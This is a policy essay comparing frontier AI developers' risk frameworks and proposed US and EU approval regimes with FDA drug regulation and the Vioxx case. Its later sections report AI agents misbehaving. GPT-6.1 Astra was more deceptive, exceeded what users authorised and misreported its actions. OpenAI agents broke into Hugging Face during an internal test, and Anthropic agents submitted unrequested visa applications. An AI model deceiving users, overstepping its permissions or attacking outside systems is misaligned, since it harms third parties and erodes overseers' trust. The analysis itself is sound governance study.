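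Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Each report must describe the threats, evidence, safeguards and remaining risk, and include a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. At least 200 employees see the full report. Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the fourth threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's directors, asks for it.

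This is the closest these policies come to the FDA's benefit-risk framework, but it differs in two large ways. The FDA reaches its conclusion before a drug goes on sale, whereas Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release, so its public account of a model's benefits can come months after the release. The FDA also breaks its judgement into rows that critics can dispute one at a time, while Anthropic has to explain its conclusion but has no set method for reaching it.

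### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities. For some of these levels, its 2025 framework calls for a safety case, which an internal governance body reviews. In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised to go ahead with a risky application only where "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague risk threshold because it depends entirely on how Google applies it.

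Meta's 2025 framework starts from possible disasters, such as the spread of a biological weapon, instead of a model's abilities. Meta assesses how much a model would help someone cause such a disaster. If the model would help significantly, Meta does not release it, and if the disaster would be impossible without the model, Meta stops developing it. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call such rules tripwires and note that Meta describes its safeguards only in general terms. Meta also assesses a model's benefits alongside its risks.

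| Developer | What triggers extra safeguards or a halt | Who decides | How benefits count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches a higher risk tier, or OpenAI cannot rule this out | Company leadership, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Implicitly, in the choice of an acceptable level |
| Anthropic | A model crosses one of four capability thresholds | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Openly, in the Risk Reports |
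| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level | A governance body inside the company | In general principles, with no stated method |
| Meta | A model would help significantly with a catastrophic scenario | Senior managers | Openly, in a separate assessment |

Ziosi and colleagues find that companies apply their thresholds so differently that outsiders struggle to compare their decisions. Many companies also leave out a safety margin, an allowance for tests that miss an ability or safeguards that fail. OpenAI includes one by treating a model as having reached a threshold when it can't rule that out, but it doesn't say how large its margins are.

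### The case for limiting risk directly

The risk a model poses depends on its abilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first choose a risk threshold, then work out which abilities would push the risk above it.

Suppose a company decides that a model may add at most one chance in 10,000 a year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Suppose also that 200 people a year seriously attempt such an attack, and that the model raises each one's chance of success by one in 100,000. Without safeguards, the model adds about 200 ÷ 100,000, or one chance in 500, each year. That is 20 times the limit, so the safeguards would have to stop 95% of these people from getting useful help. A weaker model that raised each person's chance by one in two million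 would be at the limit without safeguards, so the company should set its capability threshold at that level of ability.

Setting a limit on acceptable risk has several advantages. A company can use the same limit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that it doesn't spend heavily on a small danger while neglecting a larger one. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And a regulator that imposes a limit can let companies find the cheapest way to meet it.

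The weakness of this calculation is that no AI company knows how many people would attempt an attack. If the number is 10 a year rather than 200, the same model needs no safeguards. Governments have intelligence about would-be attackers, while companies know what their models can do and how people use them, so neither can do the calculation well alone. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to choose the lower number. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that no single person can steer the result, and having regulators check the estimates.

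Koessler and colleagues discuss two other objections. The first is that developers can't foresee every effect of a general-purpose technology or take responsibility for all of them, so somebody has to decide which harms count. The second is that people disagree about the value of a life and about how cautious to be when little is known. They reply that companies already make these choices, without stating them, whenever they release a model.

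They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to settle them, because the estimates are so unreliable. For now, they think companies should rely mostly on capability thresholds, which can be tested. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the advantage of risk thresholds, because a company that may dismiss an inconvenient estimate as unreliable can still justify the decision it wants.

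The estimates would also have to combine a model's risks. American regulators once set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, each 30 in a million, but later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers mostly judge each danger on its own. If a model had ten unrelated dangers, each just under a limit of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one disaster would be about one in 100.

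### As low as reasonably practicable

A product under the limit may still be more dangerous than it needs to be. Many industries therefore use two limits. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

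Suppose a new safeguard would prevent two expected deaths a year, and the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify spending up to $20 million a year. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the company must pay for the safeguard unless it costs more than $60 million a year. Critics say that the rule makes companies too cautious and discourages innovation. They also find it vague, since it doesn't specify the multiple, which this example arbitrarily sets at three.

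None of the four AI developers has adopted a rule of this kind, but they also have to decide how much to put into reducing risk. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It had also paused some training for two weeks, and reported great expense and delay from making its research systems more secure. OpenAI's own framework allows it to stop adding safeguards once the risk is acceptable, whereas ALARP would require it to continue until it could show that the burden of the next safeguard far outweighed the benefit.

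### How benefits should change the limit

Koessler and colleagues argue that larger expected benefits justify a higher limit on risk. Benefits should count in setting the limit, but not in checking whether a model meets it. Otherwise a company can claim new benefits each time a model exceeds the limit.

The FDA, by contrast, has no fixed limit on risk and weighs each drug's benefits when it decides whether to approve that drug. This flexibility is less dangerous when the agency deciding earns nothing from sales. The case for fixing the limit beforehand is stronger when a company judges its own product.

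Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries. The results vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators also demand extra caution about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit for an accident that kills 10 × N people is a yearly probability of

0.00001 / N².

The Dutch rule limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 people to one in 100,000. For 100 deaths, the limit is one in 10 million. Under expected-value reasoning, a disaster ten times larger would be acceptable at a tenth of the probability, but the Dutch rule lowers the limit to a hundredth. For a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the limit would be one in 100,000 trillion a year. No AI developer could show that it had met that limit, so developers can't simply copy a rule designed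 for power stations.

The alternative is to compare costs and benefits directly. The shipping industry did this by adopting aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, measuring benefit by company revenue. If airlines earned $1 billion for each death they caused, for example, one death every ten years would be acceptable for a shipping line with revenue of $100 million a year. Revenue is a poor measure of benefit for AI. It leaves out most of the value of a scientific discovery that anyone can use, and it counts as a benefit the money a chatbot earns by keeping lonely people talking for hours.

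Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis suits decisions with this much uncertainty, partly because some harms are hard to express in money. Koessler and colleagues see the same difficulties but think the method may be necessary, because perhaps no other industry offers comparable benefits. They would prefer regulators to set the risk limits, because most of the people a model puts at risk are not its developer's customers.

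### Marginal risk and the slowly rising total

Many developers judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing technology already poses. This is often the right comparison. When researchers bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, for example, it mattered that weaker models could find the same software flaws. But developers should measure the added risk as an absolute number rather than a percentage increase. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

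The result also depends on the baseline, and developers may choose human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or their competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect if the baseline keeps moving. Suppose existing models create a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and every new release raises the total by 10%. Each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. Measured against the original baseline, however, the risk more than doubles by the eighth release, and by the twentieth it is 6.7 times as high (1.1^20), or about one in 150 each year.

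A similar problem arises when developers measure marginal risk against models that their competitors have yet to release. Suppose two companies can each build a model that would create a 1% risk of catastrophe, and releasing both models would create no more risk than releasing one. Each company expects the other to go ahead, concludes that its own marginal risk is zero, and releases its model. Both calculations are correct given what each company expects, but there would have been no risk if neither had released.

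Drug researchers call a version of this problem biocreep. In some trials, a company has to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If an antibiotic cures 80% of patients and each successor is five percentage points worse than the last, the fourth successor cures 60%, even though every drug passed its trial. The remedy is to keep comparing new drugs with the best treatment or with what would happen without treatment.

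OpenAI and Anthropic measure some risks against fixed baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with known biological and chemical weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best models of 2023. These baselines don't change as the industry releases new models. But they only help a developer judge whether a model is dangerous, and the developer may still consider its competitors when deciding how to respond.

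Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the overall danger had changed, announce the decision publicly, and check that its release would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. The last condition is a test of marginal risk, so it would not prevent overall risk from rising slowly over successive releases.

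Anthropic now requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. The company must then also compare its safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. These requirements make it harder to rely on marginal risk without drawing attention. But total risk would still rise if every developer had such a board and every board accepted that its own company's contribution was small.

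### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release in late September. The new model was better at persisting with a task when it met an obstacle, but it was also more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what its user had authorised.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." A developer has to keep a model within its instructions without making it "lazy", meaning that it gives up whenever something goes wrong. Jain said that 6.1 was less lazy but did not quite meet the bar for staying within its permissions and telling users accurately what it had done.

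Suppose that in 10,000 tasks, GPT-6.1 Astra finishes 500 more than GPT-6 Astra, each worth $10, but also takes one more unauthorized action. The extra tasks are worth $5,000, so the new model is better only if that action does less than $5,000 of damage on average. Deleting a customer's database could easily do more. If the model also hides what it did, the customer finds out later and the damage grows.

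OpenAI published no such numbers. Its tiers for loss of control wouldn't have supplied a limit either, because they describe what a model can do, and 6.1 failed on what it tended to do. So outsiders can't inspect the standard behind the decision. The decision was probably still a good one, because users could keep GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement.

The older model was hardly safe by comparison, as its attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations showed.

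Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone debated OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, he compared OpenAI to a carmaker that knows its brakes sometimes fail, and asked why the standard should be different for an AI agent. The comparison is persuasive because a driver can buy another car with working brakes. It fits less well when the fault comes with something people badly need, as with natalizumab. Every brake also has some failure rate, and Baronchelli noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew how likely this model was to cause harm.

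In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, Jackson (2026) praised the decision but objected to OpenAI being the one to make it. Some users had responded by promising to switch to Anthropic, and a competitor might take advantage of the delay. Jackson also thought OpenAI had earned little trust, since its agents had repeatedly attacked outside organisations and it had apparently waited weeks before telling Australian officials about one intrusion. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed the decision and called for independent oversight.

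One good decision to withhold a product does little to answer this criticism, because a company never needs permission to withhold. Outside control matters when a company wants to release a product that it should not release.

Withholding the model from customers also leaves some of the danger in place, because an AI model, unlike a shelved drug, can still act inside the company that built it. OpenAI's worst incidents had come from internal tests. The company did not say whether it would keep testing 6.1 internally, but it did say it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since followed. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem, so a better score from a later version would need confirmation from tests its developers had not used in training.

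### Merck and rofecoxib

The drug company Merck had to make a similar judgement about its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, and made it badly. The drug went on the American market in 1999. It was designed to avoid the stomach ulcers and bleeding that older painkillers such as naproxen can cause.

In 2000, a Merck trial called VIGOR compared rofecoxib with naproxen in about 8,000 arthritis patients, who took the drugs for nine months on average. For every 1,000 patients, rofecoxib prevented about 16 ulcers and other stomach problems, five of them serious. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, or about four extra for every 1,000 patients. The published article included only 17 of the 20 because the other three happened after a cutoff date for reporting heart problems.

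Merck's explanation was that naproxen protects the heart. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out. But naproxen would have had to prevent about four-fifths of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Merck could have tested the explanation with a large trial designed to measure heart risk, but it never completed one and kept promoting the drug heavily. Merck and the FDA did not agree on new label wording about heart attacks until April 2002.

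Merck also had evidence that others lacked. In April 2001 it analyzed two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss and found 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 on a placebo. Researchers who later read the company's internal documents found that it had not promptly given this analysis to the FDA.

A trial tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. Patients on the drug had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at a rate of 1.50 per 100 people a year, against 0.78 on a placebo, or one extra event for about every 140 people who took the drug for a year. The trial's outside safety board recommended stopping the trial, and within about a week, on 30 September 2004, Merck withdrew rofecoxib worldwide. An FDA scientist and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease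 in the United States.

Even then, experts disagreed about whether rofecoxib's benefits outweighed its risks. In February 2005, the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market with restrictions, since some patients got relief from nothing else. Merck never brought it back. The clearer failure was that for years patients and doctors had to decide whether to use the drug without a fair account of its risk.

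### What developers know and what they stand to lose

The case for letting developers decide is that they know their models best and suffer when something goes wrong. OpenAI had the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone else and acted on them within weeks. A government agency would have needed time to get access, hire people who could interpret the results, and repeat the tests. A company whose model causes a disaster can also expect to lose customers and investors.

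Merck had two reasons to be careful. It knew more about rofecoxib than anyone, and it had a great deal to lose. But it preferred the explanation that let it keep selling the drug. Its shares fell by about a quarter on the day of the withdrawal, and it later paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits. The drug had been earning about $2.5 billion a year, though, so each year of delay brought in roughly half the amount of the settlement. Merck also received that revenue immediately, while any settlement was uncertain and years away.

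Concern for its reputation makes a company more careful only when people can trace harm to its product. Heart attacks are common, so doctors could not tell which patients who had one while taking rofecoxib would have had one anyway. Some AI harms are easier to trace, such as when an AI agent breaks into the systems of a company that keeps good records. But an attacker who got help from a chatbot has no reason to say which one, and if several models could have given the same help, each developer can blame the others.

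AI developers currently decide what risk is acceptable, but Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties determine which companies must make a safety argument and whether the argument is good enough.

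## Government approval before release

A drug company can't sell a product until a regulator agrees that it is safe enough, even if the company is already sure. Under this system, called approval regulation, the regulator can both require tests and refuse permission. Carpenter and Ezell explain that this combination makes companies test more than they otherwise would.

Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that its new model is safe, and expects to profit from releasing any model that is more likely to be safe than not. Without regulation, it releases the model with no further tests. Now suppose a regulator requires a 95% chance of safety, and that a safe model always passes a certain kind of test while a dangerous one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, each pass doubles the odds that the model is safe, from 4 to 1 to 8, 16 and then 32 to 1. Two passes bring the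 probability to 94% and a third brings it to 97%, so the company has to run three tests instead of none.

Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from the required tests rather than from the agency's decision. Drug companies make most of their money from their newest products, so even a very profitable company needs to keep the regulator's trust to get its next drugs approved. AI developers might need that trust even more, since they replace their models every few months.

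### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Approval works for medicines partly because of what medicines are and how companies make and sell them. In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that approval relies on and doubted that frontier AI met them. Frontier AI has since come closer to meeting some of them.

A regulator has to know what it is approving. A medicine is usually a fixed molecule, but developers and their customers keep altering AI models. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with two sets of safeguards, and it is unclear whether they would have needed one approval or two. Drug law partly addresses this problem by requiring new approval for a major change, such as a new dose, and only a report for a minor one. With AI it is harder to tell which changes are minor, because a little extra training can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

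Identifying the companies is easier, because only a few can afford to train the most capable models and the government already knows who they are. But a business that builds a product on someone else's model may choose its own safeguards while knowing too little about the model to test it properly. Supervision also requires staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and there is no comparable workforce supervising AI developers.

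The hardest condition to meet is that testers can measure the risk. Drug reviewers can usually estimate the probability of the harms they expect, such as liver damage. AI testers may be able to list possible disasters but not say how likely they are, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. The list may also be incomplete. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, stress tests of the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

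Testers have become much better at measuring dangerous abilities since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, can report how often a model breaks into a simulated company network. But the probability of a real attack also depends on who tries and what stops them. A regulator that refused permission based on ability alone would block some models that pose little real danger. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against imposing the strictest rule whenever someone can imagine a terrible outcome, without considering how people would respond to the threat.

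The regulator also has to be able to see the tests. A drug company can't easily hide a trial, because hospitals and volunteers know about it. An AI developer can test a model in private as often as it likes and report only the best result. If dangerous models pass a test one time in five, a developer that tests five versions of a dangerous model has a 67% chance that at least one passes. Drug regulators reduce this problem by having companies register each trial before it starts, and an AI regulator could do the same or run the tests itself. Training a frontier model is harder to hide than testing one, because it needs a huge data centre whose owner could report it.

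Finally, someone has to enforce the rules. Insurers, doctors and pharmacists help keep unapproved drugs off the market. In June 2026, a US export order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 the same evening, which showed that the government could stop an American company from serving a model. It has no such control over a model running in China or over weights that people have already downloaded. A strict American rule might also drive some development abroad. Carpenter and Ezell point to a more hopeful precedent in medicine, where Europe once had looser rules than the United States and tightened them, though this took decades.

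A law could close several of these gaps, for instance by stating which changes to a model need a new approval, but it can't supply a reliable way to measure the risk. Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from lighter rules first, as drug regulators did. In 1906 Congress gave the government power only to inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones, and it did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. They acknowledge that this gradual approach is risky for AI because the first serious disaster might be too severe to recover from.

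### The case for approval

The main argument for approval is that the company, rather than the public, should have to find the dangers. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, sees this as the promise of an FDA for AI, which would make developers check their systems for harm before release. It also worries that companies would learn to treat the checks as a formality, that the industry would come to control the agency, and that a new agency would distract from the powers existing agencies have.

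In *Safe before sale*, a 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop praise the FDA for identifying risks at every stage, from before a product is designed until after it goes on sale (as quoted by the AI Now Institute). A regulator that has followed a product for years knows which questions to ask when the company applies for permission to sell it. If they are right, a single test in the week before an AI model's release would copy the least useful part of the FDA's system.

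Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, also supported government approval in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. He called for rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could not tell what form the risks would take and feared that strict laws would impose useless work and miss the real dangers, so it supported disclosure laws instead. Because of Claude Mythos Preview, he concluded that the risks had become definite enough for binding rules.

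Under Amodei's plan, models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government licenses and inspects.

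The FDA weighs the benefits of each use of a medicine, which seems impossible to do for a chatbot. The comparison with aircraft avoids this difficulty, because the FAA checks whether an aircraft meets a safety standard and does not weigh its risks against the value of each passenger's journey. An AI regulator could likewise test for a few severe dangers without weighing the benefits of each use. However, it would then no longer be making a benefit-risk assessment, and might refuse a dangerous model whose benefits were large enough to justify the danger.

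Aviation also shows how private testing can go wrong. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and its officials did not fully understand a new flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A tester that depends on an AI company for income or information may miss a similarly serious fault in a model.

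By November, Anthropic had turned its ideas into a draft law. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models and let registered outsiders review them. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge of this, and no other agency could suspend a model.

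Anthropic's draft would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas drug approval puts it on the manufacturer. Frances Kelsey did not foresee thalidomide's birth defects, so she would probably have lost if she had needed to convince a judge that the drug would soon seriously injure more than 50 people. The draft would protect developers from arbitrary officials, which Anthropic has good reason to want after June, but it would give little protection against a danger that nobody has yet identified.

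### The case against approval

The newsletter *Out of Control* published *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* after Hassett's remark about AI models being "proven safe". The article focuses on the benefits that people lose while they wait for approval, and hardly anyone blames officials for that loss. Delaying a general-purpose model could be worse than delaying a drug, because it would hold back medical research, software security and many other kinds of work at once.

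The article also argues that approval protects large companies, which can pay for lawyers and withstand long waits, from competition by start-ups and university laboratories. This depends on which developers the rules cover. The framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover only developers that build very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. Most start-ups would be exempt, but so would a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

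Another objection is that models produce text and images, so requiring a licence to release one may amount to requiring a licence to speak, which the US Constitution rarely allows. An official who could refuse a model for any reason might refuse it for its political answers, so limiting the tests to weapons and cyberattacks would weaken this objection.

The Cato Institute fears that an agency that could veto releases would punish companies the government dislikes. It thinks the White House has already created a disguised licensing system, because Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the restrictions on Fable 5 lifted. It predicts that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for that prediction because, by the Institute's own account, Anthropic said it had tested the model with officials and been assured that it was safe. It is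 better evidence that the government can act without a published standard, written reasons or an appeal.

This criticism partly supports a formal approval law. The Cato Institute considers FDA-style approval a bad way to govern AI, but concedes that under a process set up by Congress, officials would at least have to give reasons and follow known rules. It wants Congress to pass a narrow law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do.

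### What delay has cost in medicine

The best-known attempt to measure the cost of drug approval is a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman. He compared the years before and after the 1962 amendments, which required proof that a drug works. Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year in the United States before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used earlier drug sales to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and concluded that the law had caused nearly all of the fall. He estimated that patients wasted less money on useless drugs but lost more by going without good ones, for a net loss of about 6% of spending on prescription drugs.

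Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the two countries differed only in their rules, other causes cut the number to about a third in both, and American regulation halved what remained in the United States. FDA officials also argued that the number of important new drugs had barely changed, which would mean that many of the missing drugs were minor variations on existing ones.

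Peltzman's result is less relevant to AI than opponents of approval might hope. Kelsey stopped thalidomide under the 1938 safety law, which let a drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Peltzman estimated the cost of the changes Congress made in 1962, when it ended automatic approval and required proof of effectiveness. Most current proposals for AI would not require developers to prove that a model is useful.

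In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for meeting deadlines, and reviews became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated, as an extreme upper limit, that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of 56,000 years, so even their lowest estimate of the benefit was two and a half times their highest estimate of the harm.

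That same year, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed this using the agency's own records. A 2017 study of 222 new medicines found that about a third had safety problems after approval. Problems were more common when the FDA had approved a medicine close to a deadline, but less common when the review had taken under 200 days.

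A quick review can still be careful, since strong applications may need less time. The danger seems greater when the deadline arrives and a reviewer still has doubts. Hiring more reviewers can shorten the wait without lowering the standard for approval, but a deadline alone may lower it.

Some claims about deaths from delay also need caution. *Out of Control* notes that the FDA approved propranolol, the first widely used beta blocker, three years after Europe did, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites estimates that delays to such drugs cost thousands of lives a year. But the large trials that clearly showed that beta blockers save lives after heart attacks did not report results until 1981. An estimate that counts deaths after heart attacks in the 1970s therefore assumes that regulators should have acted on evidence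 they did not have. Patients did lose something by waiting, but it is hard to say how much.

The article contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model stays current. Most of those years go into research and trials, though, and the FDA usually reviews a finished application in about a year or less. A 30-day review would take up about 8% of the life of a model that stays current for a year, and a 90-day review about 25%. Users would still have the previous model during the review, so they would lose only the improvement. Even a 30-day delay would lead to many deaths if the improvement were a cure for a common cancer, but it would do little harm if the improvement were slightly better computer code.

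### What the US government has done

The American government has relied on voluntary arrangements. Under President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

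The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises officials to create a compulsory licence. This does not ban such licences, so Congress could still create one. Officials can also use powers from other laws, as they did ten days after the order when they restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The government has kept the details of its voluntary framework private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported critics' concern that officials might be deciding who gets a head start. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. The FDA publishes guidance on the evidence it wants, so drug companies can plan their trials and outsiders can complain when the agency departs from its own rules. Some secrecy makes sense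 for a test of hacking ability, because developers could train a model to pass a published test, but that doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it.

On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. They agreed to have internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire the auditors by the end of the month and aim to have the committees meet by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. The audits may produce useful information, but each company hires its own auditor, and neither the auditor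 nor the government can use the accord to stop a release.

In October, Trump also created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which has until early February to recommend further steps. Its head, Jay Clayton, said it was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Such reports would give officials more information, but officials still could not block a release.

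### Proposals in Congress

Congress is considering stronger government powers. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. The table compares four other proposals. Its sources are Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) and *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), and Baker Botts's account of Anthropic's draft.

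| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | After a serious incident outside testing |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | When its development, release or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | When it poses a near-term risk above the set limits on deaths, injuries or damage |
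| National AI Charter Act | The federal government | Before release, unless a high-risk system has won approval |

Only the charter proposal, from Representative Pramila Jayapal, resembles drug approval. Under the other three, a developer can release a model unless the government finds a reason to stop it. Jayapal's proposal would also force AI companies to separate from cloud and chip businesses and put union representatives on their boards, so a member of Congress who wanted only the safety tests might still oppose it. She has published it as an outline and has not introduced a bill.

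A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up a federal safety agency. The pause would resemble a ban on all drug sales until a regulator had a way to judge applications. How long it delayed the benefits of advanced AI would depend on how long Congress took.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January, but Trump can veto their bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, is rewriting the bill, and that her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed. The original would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's version would override only state laws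 weaker than the federal one.

### State and European rules

The states have so far moved faster than Congress. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it can fine companies that don't comply. Anthropic also supported laws in New York and Illinois, and Amodei describes all three states' laws as transparency laws. Such laws help outsiders notice when a company departs from its own policy, but California can't block a release for poor safety evidence.

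The European Union has come closer to combining testing with the power to block a release. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. A company that signs it must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if the model meets those criteria. It must also send regulators a report on the model by the time of release. The company still writes the criteria, but officials can read them and question any that seem too lenient.

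Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, require companies to reduce risks, restrict or recall models, and fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue. A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission before release, so European customers may be using a dangerous model while officials are still reading the report. The European system is closer to the American drug law of 1906 than to that of 1962, although the Commission can demand far more evidence than inspectors could in 1906.

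### Harm before release

Even a strict approval law would not have prevented the most serious AI incident of 2026. In July, agents built on OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test that encouraged the models to find and use security flaws. The research group METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. One of the models was not yet on sale, and OpenAI had not asked to release it, so a regulator that controlled only releases would have had no application to reject.

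An unreleased AI model can do harm, unlike an unapproved drug on a laboratory shelf. Carpenter and Ezell point out that someone may steal the model, and the July attack showed that it can also act on outside systems while its developer is testing it. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. The applications did far less damage than the July attack, but in both cases the people affected had not agreed to take part in a test.

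The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover development and internal use, but officials could use it only if they learned of an imminent catastrophic risk in time.

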